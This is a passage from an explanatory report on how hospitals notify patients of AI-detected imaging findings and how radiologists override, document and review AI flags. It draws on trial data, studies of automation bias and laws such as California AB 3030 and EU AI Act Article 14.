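The NOTIFY-1 researchers told both patients and clinicians, so the trial can't show how much telling the patients added. In *AI Detection of Incidental Coronary Artery Calcium to Enhance Cardiovascular Disease Prevention*, Huck, Blair and colleagues (2026) tested telling only clinicians at Mass General Brigham in Boston. They randomly assigned 660 patients with AI-detected calcium to usual care or to a group whose clinicians got a message in the electronic record and an email. The company that makes the software funded the study.

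After six months, 42.5% of patients in the notification group had started or stepped up treatment to lower cholesterol, compared with 10.1% under usual care. By 12 months, the figures were 62.7% and 19.1%. About 17% of each group had non-invasive heart imaging, so notification didn't lead to more of this imaging. Nine patients died in the notification group and two under usual care. With so few deaths, the difference may be due to chance, though researchers should watch for it in a larger trial.

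The two trials used different patients and methods, so comparing their percentages directly would mean little. But the Boston result shows that a hospital can greatly increase treatment without contacting patients. In another randomised trial, of statin reminders without scans, text messages to patients had no significant effect on their own. Healio's *‘Nudges’ could increase appropriate statin prescription in primary care practice* (2022) reports that prompts to clinicians worked and that combining the two worked best. Messaging patients therefore seems more useful as a backup to telling the doctor than as a substitute.

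The Boston poster doesn't describe a radiologist confirming each finding, but Ron Blankstein, one of the investigators, told Hall (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of AI Detection of Coronary Plaque*, that someone always has to check what the algorithm has marked. In a separate study of 5,468 scans, the software and radiologists agreed 91.4% of the time on whether a patient's calcium score was above 100. In a follow-up trial, Stanford Health Care's *Picture of Incidental Calcium To Understand Risk Estimate (PICTURE) Trial*, Stanford still has a radiologist confirm the calcium before anyone is notified.

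All of these programmes deal with conditions that develop over months or years, so they have time for a chart review, a phone call or a week's grace for the doctor. Their success is good evidence for telling patients about confirmed findings that might otherwise be forgotten, but it is little help in deciding whether to send them an unchecked warning of a brain bleed.

### Language models that read reports and draft messages

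A language model can pick out reports that contain an important finding, which is the first part of Northwestern's job, and can also write the message. Researchers usually describe accuracy using precision (also called positive predictive value) and recall (also called sensitivity).

Ish Talati of Stanford and colleagues tested two models on more than 400 reports, according to Applied Radiology's *Study Finds GPT-4 Can Reliably Flag Critical Findings in Radiology Reports* (2025). The models had to separate new critical findings from ones doctors already knew about or expected. In *Evaluation of GPT-4 ability to identify and generate patient instructions* (2024), Woo, Simon and colleagues searched 430 emergency department reports for incidental findings that weren't emergencies but probably needed follow-up.

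| Task and model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Critical findings, GPT-4 | 90.1% | 86.9% |
| Critical findings, Mistral-7B | 75.6% | 77.4% |
| Critical findings on chest X-ray reports, GPT-4 | 82.6% | 98.3% |
| Critical findings on chest X-ray reports, Mistral-7B | 75.0% | 93.1% |
| Incidental findings that might need follow-up, GPT-4 | 73.6% | 99.3% |
| Incidental findings that definitely needed follow-up, GPT-4 | 77.3% | 95.2% |

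With 73.6% precision, 264 of every 1,000 automatic messages would go to patients whose reports contained no such finding. The model misses very few of these findings, so its list is still useful if a nurse or navigator reviews it first and removes the mistakes. But GPT-4 missed about 13% of critical findings in the main test, so a hospital couldn't use it to replace the radiologist's phone call.

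Woo and colleagues also had GPT-4 write explanations for patients. Most of the explanations for correctly identified findings needed little or no revision, and the model invented no findings. But in 2.8% of cases it added recommendations it had inferred without a specific basis in the report. Such mistakes are easy to overlook because advice to have another scan in six months, for example, sounds normal.

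GPT-4 is an old model, and current ones would probably do better on both tasks. But even a better language model can't correct a false image flag by rewriting it. If the software wrongly detects a bleed and a language model turns the result into a clear, reassuring letter, the patient may be more likely to believe the error.

### Lost follow-up, false alarms and the right to know

The strongest practical reason to contact patients is that doctors overlook findings. A chest X-ray for pneumonia may also show a nodule, which the physician may forget after treating the pneumonia. Medical Xpress reports an estimate that American hospitals spend $43 million a year settling lawsuits over missed follow-up of lung findings alone. Jane Domingo, who led the Northwestern study, says patients tend to assume no news is good news. A patient who knows about the nodule can ask about a missed follow-up scan.

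Contacting only the ordering doctor is even less reliable for people without regular care. An emergency physician may recommend follow-up and never see the patient again. Griffin found that its nodule programme reached a more diverse group of patients than its lung cancer screening programme, which depends on doctors' referrals. Some of these patients may get a follow-up appointment only if the navigator calls them.

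In a survey of 8,139 patients cited by Pollock and colleagues in 2025, 95.7% preferred to get results as soon as they were available, even if their practitioner hadn't reviewed them. Tripathi and Everson (2023) report that about 95% of people with abnormal results preferred this too. This is good evidence against delaying reports for every patient.

The survey is weaker evidence for releasing AI flags. Its respondents had all used a portal to see their test results, so it left out people who avoid portals. A preference for seeing a finished test result also doesn't show that someone would want an unconfirmed warning with a one-in-five chance of being right. A fairer survey would first tell respondents how accurate the flag is and how long they would likely wait for a radiologist, then ask what they prefer.

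Jonathan Mezrich, a radiologist and lawyer at Yale, argues in RSNA's article that patients can decide for themselves whether to look at a result before their doctor is available. Nelly Tan, a radiologist who worked on both Mayo studies, adds that waiting can cause more anxiety than bad news does. Both arguments apply well to a report in a portal, but a text message about a suspected haemorrhage gives the patient much less choice because it is hard to ignore.

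There is little direct evidence on how false AI warnings affect patients, because published results from notification programmes are mostly counts of prescriptions, tests and completed follow-ups. But someone at home who reads that a scan may show bleeding in the brain has good reason to go to an emergency department, and with the teleradiology service's accuracy, most of these visits would be unnecessary. Patients might also stop taking a blood thinner without consulting a doctor, which could cause a stroke.

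True results can create extra work too. In another study that Pollock and colleagues cite, 83.8% of 249 ordering practitioners reported more calls from patients after their institution stopped delaying reports. The calls were about finished reports, which a doctor could open and explain, but if a patient called about an unconfirmed flag, the doctor might have nothing to add until a radiologist had looked at the images.

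Patients who can't reach a doctor may turn to a chatbot. Hardner describes a health technology executive who loaded his own scan results into a language model, partly to spare his busy physician. A chatbot may help someone understand a well-written report, but if it is given only a one-line warning of a suspected bleed, it has little information to explain and can't tell the patient whether the warning is correct.

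Early messages to patients about nodules are rarely worthwhile under the break-even rule. The possible benefit is larger in emergencies, but patients usually can't start the treatment themselves, so a faster call from a radiologist to a doctor achieves more than a faster message to the patient.

### What state laws require

California's AB 3030 applies when a hospital, clinic or doctor's office uses generative AI to write or speak to patients about their clinical information. The message must include a disclaimer that AI generated it and explain how to reach a human provider, employee or other appropriate person. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) listed these requirements as existing law in August 2026.

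Under the California Legislature's *Section § 1339.75*, the requirements don't apply if a licensed or certified health care provider has read and reviewed the message. A clinic that sends follow-up letters written by a language model therefore needs the disclaimer unless a nurse reviews every letter. Because the law covers only messages written by generative AI, it probably doesn't apply when ordinary detection software flags an image and triggers a fixed template, even if no human has checked the finding.

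Texas comes closer to requiring a check of the finding. Under SB 1188, a practitioner may use AI to help with diagnosis but must review all records created with it and tell patients about its use. A flag that the hospital stores in the patient's chart would arguably count as a record created with AI, and sending it to the patient without review would then be hard to defend.

A second Texas law, HB 149, requires disclosure to patients, according to the American Medical Association. Arnall Golden Gregory's *Texas Requires Providers to Make Disclosures to Patients* explains that since January 1, 2026, providers have had to disclose AI use clearly when they first provide care, with limited exceptions for emergencies. A hospital could satisfy this with a notice at check-in saying that software may examine patients' scans, but patients wouldn't learn from it whether a particular result is reliable.

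Pennsylvania's Patient Test Results Information Act, or Act 112 of 2018, requires imaging services to notify patients directly about significant abnormalities. It was the first state law of this kind, according to *Patients’ and Providers’ Preferences and Perceptions for Imaging Information for Patients*. As enacted, it gives the imaging service 20 days to send the notice and exempts inpatients and emergency patients. The notice tells the patient that the results have gone to the ordering practitioner and recommends discussing them. Like Northwestern's letter, it is a safeguard against forgotten results, and the 20-day limit leaves plenty of time for a radiologist to confirm an AI finding.

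### What to send and who should answer

A message should tell the patient what the radiologist found, how serious it is likely to be, what to do next and by when. It should also say whether the ordering physician already knows. For a small lung nodule, it might read:

> A radiologist has confirmed that your chest CT on March 3 showed a 7 mm spot on your right lung. Most spots like this are not cancer, but you should have another CT in six to twelve months. We have told your doctor. If you have not heard from the office by March 10, call our follow-up nurses at the number below.

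If AI found the spot or wrote the message, the hospital can add a sentence saying so. A link to the full report is also useful. Under federal rules, the hospital can't substitute a plain-language version when a patient asks for the report.

An image may help some patients understand the finding. BiotechHunter's *NOTIFY (New Observations Taking Information From Yesterday)* describes a planned trial that will send patients and clinicians a picture with the calcium marked, along with the score, statin advice, a link to the guidelines and a recommendation to discuss the risk together. The trial aims to enrol 40,000 people and is expected to finish in June 2032. Hospitals will also need messages in patients' own languages. Stanford's PICTURE trial accepts only people whose primary language is English, Spanish, Vietnamese, Cantonese or Mandarin, so its results may not apply to other patients.

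A portal message is a poor way to deliver an urgent finding. Even when reports were released immediately, Mayo outpatients never opened about one in five, and patients aged 60 or over typically took 4.3 hours to open the ones they did. If a radiologist confirms a lung clot after an outpatient has gone home, someone should phone, normally starting with the ordering physician or the doctor covering for them. If neither answers quickly, the American College of Radiology allows the radiologist to call the patient. Whoever calls the patient should be able to explain where to go, ask about symptoms and warn the emergency department that the patient is coming.

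For less urgent findings, the patient needs a phone number that someone will answer when the message arrives. That person must be able to open the report and arrange the next step. Unlike a general switchboard, the ordering physician's office can do this, as can Northwestern's nurses or Griffin's navigator, who also help people without a regular doctor.

Hospitals can time these messages without delaying access to the report. The American College of Radiology notes that federal guidance doesn't require an email, text or push notification when a result first becomes available. A hospital could therefore post a signed report to the portal at 11 p.m. and notify the patient at 8 a.m., when nurses are at their desks. For a worrying report, Mezrich recommends calling the patient's provider before release, so the provider is ready to follow up.

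## When a radiologist overrides an AI flag

If software flags a bleed and the signed report describes none, a hospital's database may record only that the two disagree. This is a discordance, which means any disagreement between the AI output and the signed report. Four different events can produce one:

| Event | AI output | Did the radiologist open the flag before signing? | Signed report |
|---|---|---|---|
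| Considered override | Bleed | Yes | No bleed |
| Unviewed flag | Bleed | No | No bleed |
| Late flag | Bleed, but only after signing | No, it had not arrived | No bleed |
| Positive report without a flag | No bleed | There was no flag | Bleed |

In a considered override, the radiologist has weighed the software's evidence and rejected it. When a flag goes unviewed, the radiologist may have read the scan carefully and correctly, but without checking the spot the software marked. A late flag adds new information after the report is finished, so somebody needs to reopen the scan. When a radiologist reports a bleed without a flag, the software has usually missed it, and the hospital and the manufacturer should want to know.

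To tell these events apart, the system has to store when the flag arrived, when the radiologist first opened it and when they signed the report. A radiologist can still open a flag and dismiss it without thinking, so these times show only that the radiologist had a chance to consider the flag before signing.

### Disagreements about lung clots

The largest study of such disagreements comes from an American academic health system that introduced software for pulmonary embolism at eight sites between August 2019 and July 2022. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, tracked 117,063 CT scans for suspected lung clots, signed by 389 radiologists, from before and after the change. The software moved flagged scans to the top of the worklist and showed an orange alert with a preview of the suspicious image. Results from both the software and the radiologist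 were available for 53,880 scans:

| | Radiologist reported a clot | Radiologist reported no clot |
|---|---|---|
| Software flagged a clot | 8.92% (about 4,810 scans) | 1.74% (about 940) |
| Software did not flag a clot | 1.57% (about 850) | 87.77% (about 47,290) |

The average radiologist agreed with 84% of positive flags and 97% of negative results. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues conclude that radiologists accept negative results more readily, but the same gap could appear if radiologists ignored the software completely. If they did, and their reports were always right, software with 85% sensitivity and 98% specificity would produce the same agreement rates because about nine in ten scans show no clot.

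It is also unclear how many of the 940 rejected flags radiologists considered before overriding them. The system recorded whether a radiologist hovered the pointer over the image behind the flag, and the median radiologist did so for 32% of flags. A separate calculation that counted only hovering before the report was signed gave an average of 24%. These figures can't show how many flags went unseen, because a radiologist could notice the orange alert without hovering. The median radiologist had already opened the scan when 99.7% of their alerts arrived.

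Radiologists rejected about 30% of positive flags in the first year and about 12% by the second, then the rate roughly levelled off. The median radiologist's rejection rate fell from about 20% to zero over five years. At the 95th percentile, the rate fell from about 65% to 30% by the second year, then rose again to about 50%.

Some of this variation is probably noise. The 44 radiologists who read the fewest scans read only 300 between them, which would produce about 32 flags. A radiologist who sees two flags and rejects one has a rejection rate of 50%. Women rejected 11.6% of positive flags and men rejected 18.0%, but that comparison covers only 45 women and 101 men. Neither years of experience nor time of day made a clear difference.

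Radiologists who hovered moderately often were the most likely to agree with positive flags:

| Group | Radiologists | Flags hovered over before signing | Positive flags rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest engagement | 39 | 8.3% | 19.1% |
| Second quarter | 38 | 17.8% | 12.3% |
| Third quarter | 38 | 26.3% | 9.1% |
| Highest engagement | 38 | 44.5% | 19.2% |

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that radiologists at the low end bypass the alerts, while those at the high end examine them closely and find reasons to reject them. If so, two radiologists with the same rejection rate may be reaching it in very different ways. The data can't confirm this, because a radiologist who already doubts a flag may be more likely to inspect it.

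### What the follow-up scans add

Of 35,896 patients with an initial AI-assisted scan, 1,375 (3.8%) had another scan within 30 days, which gives a rough check on the first result. The paper doesn't give subgroup sizes, but its percentages and test statistics are consistent with 26 patients whose first AI flag the radiologist had rejected and 48 whose clot the radiologist had reported but the AI had not flagged.

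| First scan | Both found a clot on the second scan | Only the radiologist found a clot | Both found no clot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist rejected the flag (about 26 patients) | 8 | 1 | 17 |
| Only the radiologist found a clot (about 48 patients) | 7 | 15 | 26 |

The paper emphasises that no patient with a rejected flag had the same disagreement on the second scan, but the radiologist reported a clot on that scan in about nine of the 26 patients. Some of these clots may have already been present at the first scan, and others may have formed between the scans.

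Similarly, when only the radiologist had reported a clot on the first scan, the radiologist and the AI both found no clot on 54% of second scans. Treatment or the body itself can dissolve a clot, so the radiologist was not necessarily wrong the first time. Even when both had found a clot on the first scan, both found one again in only 36% of returning patients.

The returning patients are also unlikely to be typical. The published percentages imply that radiologists rejected a flag on the first scan of roughly 500 patients, and only about one in 20 came back for another scan, presumably because something still worried their doctors. A hospital therefore can't use the 9-in-26 figure to estimate how often its radiologists reject true flags.

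### Learning or growing deference

Rejections may have fallen because radiologists learned that the flags were usually right, or because they stopped questioning them. The rejection rate alone can't separate the two. Suppose 85 of every 100 flags are true:

| Invented example, per 100 flags | Flags rejected | True clots rejected | False flags accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 30 | 19 | 4 |
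| Later, after learning | 12 | 1 | 4 |
| Later, after growing deference | 12 | 8 | 11 |

In both later cases, radiologists reject 12% of flags. If they have learned, they find nearly all the true clots and still catch most false flags. If they have come to defer more to the AI, they also find more clots than before, but 11 patients get a false diagnosis and may be given a blood thinner they don't need.

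To tell these apart, a hospital would need experts to read a random sample of each year's flagged scans, including those where the radiologist agreed with the flag. The experts shouldn't know what the software or the original radiologist had concluded. If the hospital checked only rejected flags, it would miss the false flags that radiologists had accepted.

A reading experiment would test more directly whether radiologists defer to the AI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists read the same 20 brain scans with and without software, at least four weeks apart. Half the scans included a false flag. A hospital that repeated such a test every year could see whether its radiologists were becoming more likely to accept false flags.

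A radiologist who relied heavily on the software would probably find fewer of the clots it missed. Radiologists in the health system kept reporting clots on 2–3% of unflagged scans, which is some evidence that heavy reliance was not widespread, but the rate fell sharply for the median radiologist.

The flags themselves may have changed too. If the software kept flagging the same share of scans, accepting 18 more of every 100 flags should have added nearly two clot diagnoses per 100 scans. The monthly diagnosis rate did not obviously rise, though it varied between 7% and 14%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues say the software's core functions stayed the same while its interface improved. A yearly count of flags and the dates of software updates would help test whether the flags changed.

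Death rates can't answer the question. The paper describes mortality as roughly unchanged, but 30-day mortality rose from 4.34% before the software was introduced to 5.13% afterwards, a difference of about five standard errors. The later period included the COVID-19 pandemic, and a larger share of its scans came from emergency departments, so the software may not have contributed to the rise.

### Too much trust and too little

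Of the 65 American teleradiologists who responded to a survey by Del Gaizo and colleagues, 33 trusted their haemorrhage software when it agreed with their own reading, but only two (3.1%) did when it disagreed. Their distrust was reasonable, because nearly four in five of the software's flags at their service were wrong. If radiologists there missed 1% of the flagged bleeds and rejected every false flag, only about one in 400 rejected flags would have marked a real bleed.

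Even so, 21 respondents (32.3%) felt legally vulnerable when they overrode the software. Researchers have since examined this fear with mock juries. Twenty respondents said frequent false flags made them second-guess their decisions, and one commented that the software "could potentially 'frame' me". Some complained that results arrived late. The survey is small and measures opinions, which may differ from what radiologists do at work.

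In experiments, radiologists can trust software far too much. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

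These figures probably exaggerate the danger in hospitals, because the researchers simulated the AI and chose its mistakes. The result also matters for scans without flags, because experts in the same experiment were as susceptible as trainees when the AI wrongly downgraded a suspicious finding, according to another review, *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026).

*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 radiography experiment, found a smaller effect. Correct feedback improved participants' accuracy by 13.4 percentage points, and incorrect feedback reduced it by 4.8 points. On these figures, feedback helps on average if the AI is right more than about 26% of the time. Students gained 13.0 points when the AI was right and lost 9.6 when it was wrong, so their threshold is about 42%.

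Radiologists can also give correct AI output too little weight. In an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, cited by Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays underweighted the AI's predictions, a tendency Agarwal's team calls automation neglect. The opposite tendency, accepting automated advice too readily, is called automation bias. According to the interaction review, early distrust can turn into over-reliance as a user becomes familiar with the software. The same radiologist may therefore show both tendencies at different times.

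Showing radiologists why the software flagged a finding doesn't necessarily help. The *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* review cites a randomised study in which biased AI predictions reduced clinicians' accuracy by 9.1 to 11.3 percentage points, and explanations did not prevent the drop. It also reports that heat maps often mark the wrong part of a chest X-ray.

Radiologists' stated reasons can show whether the AI made them look at the image again or only reassured them, which agreement rates don't show. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, a 2026 study of mammography, residents explained why they had revised their readings after seeing the AI output. When they changed the category, some said the AI had drawn attention to something they had overlooked, and others said they trusted it more than their own judgment.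 When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI.

### Recording a reason

A hospital can ask for an explanation in three ways:

- **A reject button** sits beside the flag. One click records who disagreed and when, which helps separate an override from an unviewed flag but doesn't explain it.
- **Reason codes** are a short menu, with choices such as "image artefact" or "old finding". They take a few seconds and are easy to count.
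- **Free text** lets the radiologist describe something the menu doesn't cover. It takes longest, and someone has to read it later.

The system can fill in most of the record itself. For the patient scanned at 2:00 a.m., whose bleed the software flagged at 2:12, it might look like this:

| Field | Example entry | Who fills it in |
|---|---|---|
| Scan and suspected finding | Head CT, brain haemorrhage | System |
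| Software version and score | Version 3.2, score 0.94 | System |
| Flag arrived | 2:12 | System |
| Radiologist opened the flag | 3:02 | System |
| Radiologist's decision | Rejected, 3:04 | Radiologist |
| Reason | Calcium or thickened membrane | Radiologist |
| Comment (optional) | Bright falx, unchanged since last year's scan | Radiologist |
| Treating doctor already alerted? | Yes, withdrawn by phone at 3:06 | Radiologist |
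| Report signed | 3:12 | System |

A reason for overriding a flag is useful if another radiologist can check it on the images, as with "calcium or thickened membrane". "Clinical judgement" adds nothing beyond the fact that the radiologist disagreed.

The system could also compare the flag with the draft report automatically and prompt the radiologist for a reason only if they conflict. The interaction review describes a similar check, using software that reads the report. This would catch some unviewed flags before the radiologist signs, but it would also misread some reports and interrupt the radiologist unnecessarily.

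### What happens when reasons are compulsory

For years, doctors have had to explain why they override alerts when prescribing drugs. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) examined two hospitals in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia, where the prescribing system warned of problems such as allergies and duplicate drugs. A doctor could override any alert but had to choose a reason from a menu, after which a free-text box appeared.

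Between June 2015 and December 2017, doctors overrode 4,231,743 of 4,446,730 alerts, or 95.2%. About four in five overrides had a reason that explained nothing. The most common reason, given for 43.4% of overrides, was "Physician Approved Override", and another 37.7% had the menu option "No Overridden Reason Selected". The hospitals had free-text entries for only 0.3% of overrides, and 68% of those were nonsense such as "CCCC".

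Two reviewers judged 79.5% of a sample of 307 overrides appropriate, but only 43.2% of the overrides of alerts about new drug allergies. The danger was that the same quick click dismissed trivial warnings about duplicate tablets and serious ones about allergies.

Better-worded menus don't fully solve this. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a study of drug-interaction alerts in American primary care, "will monitor as recommended" accounted for 43.9% of 496 overrides. Reviewers judged 158 of the overrides (32%) inappropriate. Providers chose "other" 98 times but added an explanation in only 18 cases. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, also found that "will monitor as recommended" was the most common reason at a hospital in Medina, given for 33% of overrides. The phrase sounds more informative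 than "Physician Approved Override", but it doesn't prove that anyone did the monitoring.

Radiologists might take a menu of override reasons more seriously if they rarely saw it. In the lung-clot study, they rejected fewer than two flags per 100 scans. The teleradiology software produced about seven false flags per 100 head CTs, and the 26-finding program in the earlier example would produce about 52 per 100 clean scans. At that rate, radiologists would probably soon click through a compulsory menu without thinking.

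### Which overrides need an explanation

Hospitals could limit the burden on radiologists by requiring a reason only when they override high-confidence flags of life-threatening findings. These flags are rarer and more likely to be right, and a patient can die if the radiologist wrongly rejects one. A brief question before the radiologist signs the report might prompt a second look.

But if rejecting a flag takes more effort than accepting it, a tired radiologist may report a finding they don't really see. The cost of that pressure depends heavily on the positive predictive value. Suppose that without a prompt, radiologists wrongly reject 2% of true flags. Suppose too that the prompt corrects half of these errors but makes radiologists accept an extra 5% of the false flags:

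| Per 1,000 flags | True flags rescued | Extra false flags accepted |
|---|---|---|
| High confidence, 90% correct | 9 | 5 |
| Low confidence, 20% correct | 2 | 40 |

These rates are invented, but the contrast would hold under many other assumptions. Requiring radiologists to give a reason whenever they override a low-confidence flag could easily do more harm than good. Requiring a reason looks worthwhile for high-confidence flags if missing a true emergency is at least as harmful as accepting a false one.

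The hospital can reduce the pressure further by making it equally easy to confirm or reject a flag. A radiologist could click once to confirm the finding and name its location, or once to reject it and give a reason. The prompt should appear after the radiologist has drafted the report, so that it doesn't interrupt the reading. It should never delay an urgent call about something else on the scan.

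The hospital should also check how often "high confidence" flags have been correct among its own patients, because a score of 0.94 isn't necessarily a 94% chance that the flag is right. Some products may not show a score, though the American College of Radiology encourages manufacturers to provide one where regulation allows. Without a score, the hospital could require radiologists to give reasons for overriding flags only for a few findings whose flags have proved reliable locally.

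### American guidance and European law

The American College of Radiology's 2026 parameter on imaging AI says practices "may" monitor whether users engage with the software and how often they override or modify its results. This monitoring is meant to find users who need more training or support, and software that performs poorly. The parameter also advises practices to consider whether radiologists should report the AI output and any disagreement with it, and notes that some states may require them to report the output. It doesn't call for a reason for each override.

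A high override rate doesn't by itself show whether the radiologist or the software is at fault. If managers count it against the radiologist, they give radiologists another reason to accept false flags. A hospital would do better to use the rate to choose cases for a second look, and to exclude unviewed and late flags when calculating it.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people assigned to oversee a system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output in any particular situation. The system must also help them stay aware of automation bias.

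Article 14 doesn't require radiologists to give a reason for overriding a flag. A short menu of reasons would seem compatible with it, but software that blocked a radiologist from signing a report that contradicts its flag would be hard to reconcile with the power to override. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the law's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and working conditions as causes of automation bias. A warning in the software won't help much if the hospital gives its radiologists too little time to question a flag.

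These requirements don't yet apply to medical devices. A regulation that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed them by a year, to August 2, 2028. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that the Commission will also be able to limit requirements that duplicate existing device law. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), high-risk systems already on the market before the deadline generally fall under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A European hospital could therefore be using flagging software in 2029 that never had to meet Article 14.

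## Reviewing overridden flags

When a radiologist reports no bleed on a scan that the software flagged for one, the radiologist is probably right. If not, the patient may go home with blood inside the skull, and nobody will know until the symptoms get worse. A hospital can catch some of these mistakes by having a second radiologist look at the scan. It can also use the cases to teach its staff and check the software.

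### From disagreement to addendum

A review system can work in five steps:

1. Language-processing software reads the signed report, works out whether it describes the finding, and compares the answer with the AI output.
2. A rule selects the disagreements that need a second look.
3. A second radiologist opens the images and decides whether the finding is there.
4. If it is, a radiologist adds an addendum to the report, phones the treating doctor and records the call.
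5. The department uses the case for teaching and adds it to its records of the software's performance.

Software that misreads radiologists' reports can create a lot of unnecessary work. *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* (Topff, Steltenpool and colleagues, 2024) compared AI output with signed reports for 25,104 chest X-rays at two Dutch hospitals. The software found 5,289 disagreements, but only 35 were important missed findings. Many of the others were AI errors or trivial findings. Some arose because the radiologist had written something general, such as "known extensive disease", without listing each finding.

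Differences in wording can also make a reported finding seem to be missing. In *A real-world evaluation of the diagnostic accuracy of radiologists*, reviewers confirmed only 9.2% of the lung nodules that seemed to be missing from CT reports. Sometimes the radiologist had described the nodule with a word the software didn't recognise, such as "lesion".

A hospital can avoid much of this by asking radiologists for a yes-or-no answer. Northwell Health, a network of 19 hospitals in New York, has a required field for lung clots in its report template (Carey, 2024, *Clinical utility study confirms need for strong AI oversight*). Language software then checks the field against the rest of the report, and a person resolves any mismatch.

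### A programme for unviewed flags

Chekmeyan, Baccei and Garwood (2023), in *Cross-Check QA*, describe a review programme at a Massachusetts health system. Between March 2020 and September 2022, radiologists there read 111,674 urgent CT scans alongside Aidoc software that looked for brain haemorrhages, lung clots and neck fractures. A scan went to review only if it met three conditions:

- The radiologist's report was negative.
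- The software rated the finding as highly probable.
- The radiologist had not viewed the AI output.

The system then emailed the quality team automatically. Of the 12,412 scans that the software flagged, 46 met all three conditions, or about three every two months. A second look confirmed 26 misses, so the team reviewed about 1.8 scans for each miss it found, which is very little work. In 85% of cases, radiologists completed the addendum and documented the communication within 24 hours of the original signature, although a day is still a long wait for someone with a brain bleed.

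Cross-Check covered only flags that radiologists hadn't opened, so it provides little evidence about deliberate overrides. If 80% of the flags were correct, as with Aidoc's haemorrhage product in Stockholm, about 2,480 were false, and radiologists presumably opened and rejected most of those. If radiologists rejected 2,480 flags and 1% of those rejections were mistakes, the programme would have left about 25 missed findings undiscovered, almost as many as it caught.

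In a 2019 study at Yale, *Utility of Artificial Intelligence Tool as a Prospective Radiology Peer Reviewer*, Rao, Zohrabian and colleagues ran software on 5,585 head CTs that radiologists had already reported as showing no bleed. The radiologists had no AI output to reject, so this study didn't involve overrides either. The software flagged 28 scans, and three neuroradiologists agreed that 16 of those showed a bleed. Radiologists had missed about 1.6% of the known bleeds. HealthExec reports that one of the patients with a missed bleed came back after six days with a much larger haemorrhage.

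The Yale team found a miss in about one in 410 head CTs, compared with about one in 4,300 scans in Massachusetts. The scans differed, and so did the definition of a miss. Yale could count any bleed that the software found and the radiologist hadn't reported, while Cross-Check counted a miss only if the radiologist also hadn't opened the AI output.

### Disagreements in both directions

Northwell's review is more informative about overrides because its radiologists could see the AI output and experts checked every disagreement. It covered 32,501 CT scans for suspected lung clots between September 2021 and February 2023. The totals and percentages that Carey reports imply this breakdown:

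| First result | Scans | Experts agreed with the radiologist | Experts agreed with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the AI found a clot | 246 | 153 | 93 |
| Only the radiologist found a clot | 462 | 392 | 70 |
| Both found a clot | 2,652 | Not a disagreement | Not a disagreement |

Of the 3,137 scans with a final classification of positive, the AI alone had found the clot in 3% and the radiologist alone in 12.5%. Radiologists were right in 77% of all disagreements, but the AI was right in 38% of the 246 scans where it flagged a clot and the radiologist reported none. A hospital with similar results would have strong reason to review such scans. Radiologists may never have opened some of these flags, so their error rate when they considered a flag and rejected it could be lower.

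In contrast, *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy* found that the AI missed fewer lung clots than radiologists did. Among 717 patients with a clot, radiologists had missed 60 and the AI missed 23. That study ran the software after the radiologists had written their reports, whereas Northwell's radiologists had the AI's help while writing theirs, so the 2,652 agreements include some clots they would otherwise have missed. The products and patients may also have differed.

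### Second looks in breast screening

Breast screening has larger studies of what happens when radiologists have to reconsider their readings. These cases are less urgent than a brain bleed, but a biopsy is a more reliable check than another radiologist's opinion.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of PRAIM, a study at 12 German sites where two radiologists read every mammogram. Each radiologist could choose to use AI software from the German company Vara. The radiologist first read the images without marks from the AI. If the radiologist found nothing suspicious but the AI rated the images as highly suspicious, an alert called the safety net showed the suspicious area. The radiologist then had to accept or reject the suggestion.

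| Stage | Examinations |
|---|---|
| At least one radiologist used the software | 260,739 |
| AI score high enough for the safety net | 3,959 |
| Alert shown after a negative reading | 2,233 |
| Radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 |
| Woman recalled for more tests | 541 |
| Cancer found | 204 |

Eisemann and colleagues say these 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed, although the other radiologist's independent reading might have caught some of them. Of the 204, 61 were still confined to the milk ducts. Some of these cancers never become dangerous, so finding more of them isn't always a benefit.

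Radiologists rejected 1,156 of the alerts, slightly more than half, and the study can't show how often they were right. When radiologists rejected an alert, the woman usually had no biopsy, so a missed cancer would appear only later. The team plans to examine these cases after two to three years of follow-up. The 48% acceptance rate therefore measures only how often an alert changed a radiologist's mind.

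In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram. *Equitable impact of an AI-driven breast cancer screening workflow* (Louis, Wakelin and colleagues, 2026) describes the ASSURE study, which covered 109 sites that used DeepHealth software. If the AI score passed a threshold and the radiologist hadn't recalled the woman, a breast specialist also reviewed the images. If the specialist agreed with the AI, they discussed the case with the original radiologist, who made the final decision.

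Specialists reviewed 16,763 of 208,891 examinations, or 8%. Compared with an earlier period without the AI, cancer detection rose from 4.6 to 5.6 per 1,000 examinations and recalls rose from 10.6% to 11.1%. But radiologists also had AI help during their first reading, so the study can't show how much the second review contributed to these increases. It doesn't report how often specialists agreed with the AI or how often the first radiologists changed their decisions. Seven of its nine authors are DeepHealth employees or shareholders.

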